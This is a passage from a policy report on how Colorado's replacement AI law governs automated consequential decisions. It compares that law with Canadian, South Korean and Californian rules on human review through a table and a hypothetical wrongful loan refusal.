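The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it. The law requires the state's Attorney General to make detailed rules before it takes effect.

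Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, which the National Law Review explains as playing a meaningful role in it. This is a much wider trigger than California's. If a loan officer weighs a credit score against payslips, California's rules don't apply to the decision, but Colorado's law could, because the score may still have materially influenced it. Colorado's law also covers insurance and essential government services, which California's rules do not, and requires developers to provide documentation.

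Under Colorado's law, people can request human review only after an adverse outcome and have no right to opt out beforehand. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that they can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and request meaningful human review or reconsideration, if commercially reasonable. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) adds that the company must explain the outcome within 30 days.

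"Commercially reasonable" raises the same difficulty as Hong Kong's exception for human control that is not cost-effective. A lender could say that 20 minutes of an officer's time is unreasonable for a $300 loan, though the applicant may need the money for rent. The Attorney General could reduce the problem by stating that if a company can afford to automate thousands of decisions, it can normally afford to review the few that people contest.

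Applicants cannot sue a company under this law because only the Attorney General can enforce it. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, also criticises the law's exemptions for many industries and organisations that are likely to use the technology. Someone with a good case may therefore find that the company is exempt or that the Attorney General puts more urgent matters first.

### One loan refusal under the four regimes

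The table compares the rules as they are due to apply from January 2027.

| Regime | Trigger | Levels | Timing of human review | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: mandatory policy for federal departments | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Four, with two rules on who decides | Before the final decision at Levels III and IV | Nobody has to ask at Levels III and IV. Otherwise clients can use any existing way to challenge the decision. |
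| South Korea: PIPA | A fully automated decision affects someone's rights or obligations | A basic set of rights, and a right to refuse if the effect is significant | After a request | The person affected, with exceptions |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | A system is used in a listed high-impact area | One high-impact category | Supervision of the system, not necessarily of each case | The Act imposes the duty on companies without a request |
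| California: regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | One threshold | After the decision, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | The person affected |
| Colorado: statute | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | One threshold | After an adverse outcome | The person affected, if review is commercially reasonable |

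Suppose that in February 2027 a lender refuses someone a $9,000 loan because its AI system treated half a month's pay as a full month's, as in the porter's case. In one version, the software sends the refusal by itself. In the other, an officer with the authority to approve the loan studies the score and the payslip but misses the mistake.

Canada's directive covers neither version if the lender is a private bank, but it can apply to loans that the government administers. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for help with repaying student loans describes a check that compares some borrowers' reported income with their tax records. If the figures differ, as they easily could for someone who has just changed jobs, the borrower must send documents to explain why, and can ask for reconsideration if they are concerned about the decision.

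In South Korea, the applicant refused by software would use the Credit Information Act. The applicant refused by the officer could not use that Act's rule on automated evaluation, because an employee took part in the decision. Loan screening is a high-impact area under the AI Basic Act, so the companies responsible for the system would need a way for people to supervise it and explain its results. That might help the lender discover that the system misreads payslips, but it would not by itself get the applicant the officer refused a second decision.

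In California, a loan refusal made by software alone is a significant decision, and the lender would have to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. A refusal reviewed by a loan officer would fall outside the rules. California's privacy law also exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this probably includes much of what a bank keeps in a loan file. The regulations may therefore give an applicant to an ordinary bank no protection, whether or not an officer reviews the refusal.

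Colorado is the only one of the four where both applicants might be able to demand a human review, if the lender is not exempt. The score determined the automatic refusal and probably influenced the officer too. Each applicant could have the income figure corrected and ask someone to reconsider the loan. If the lender replied that a review was not commercially reasonable, the applicants could complain to the Attorney General but could not sue under the new law.
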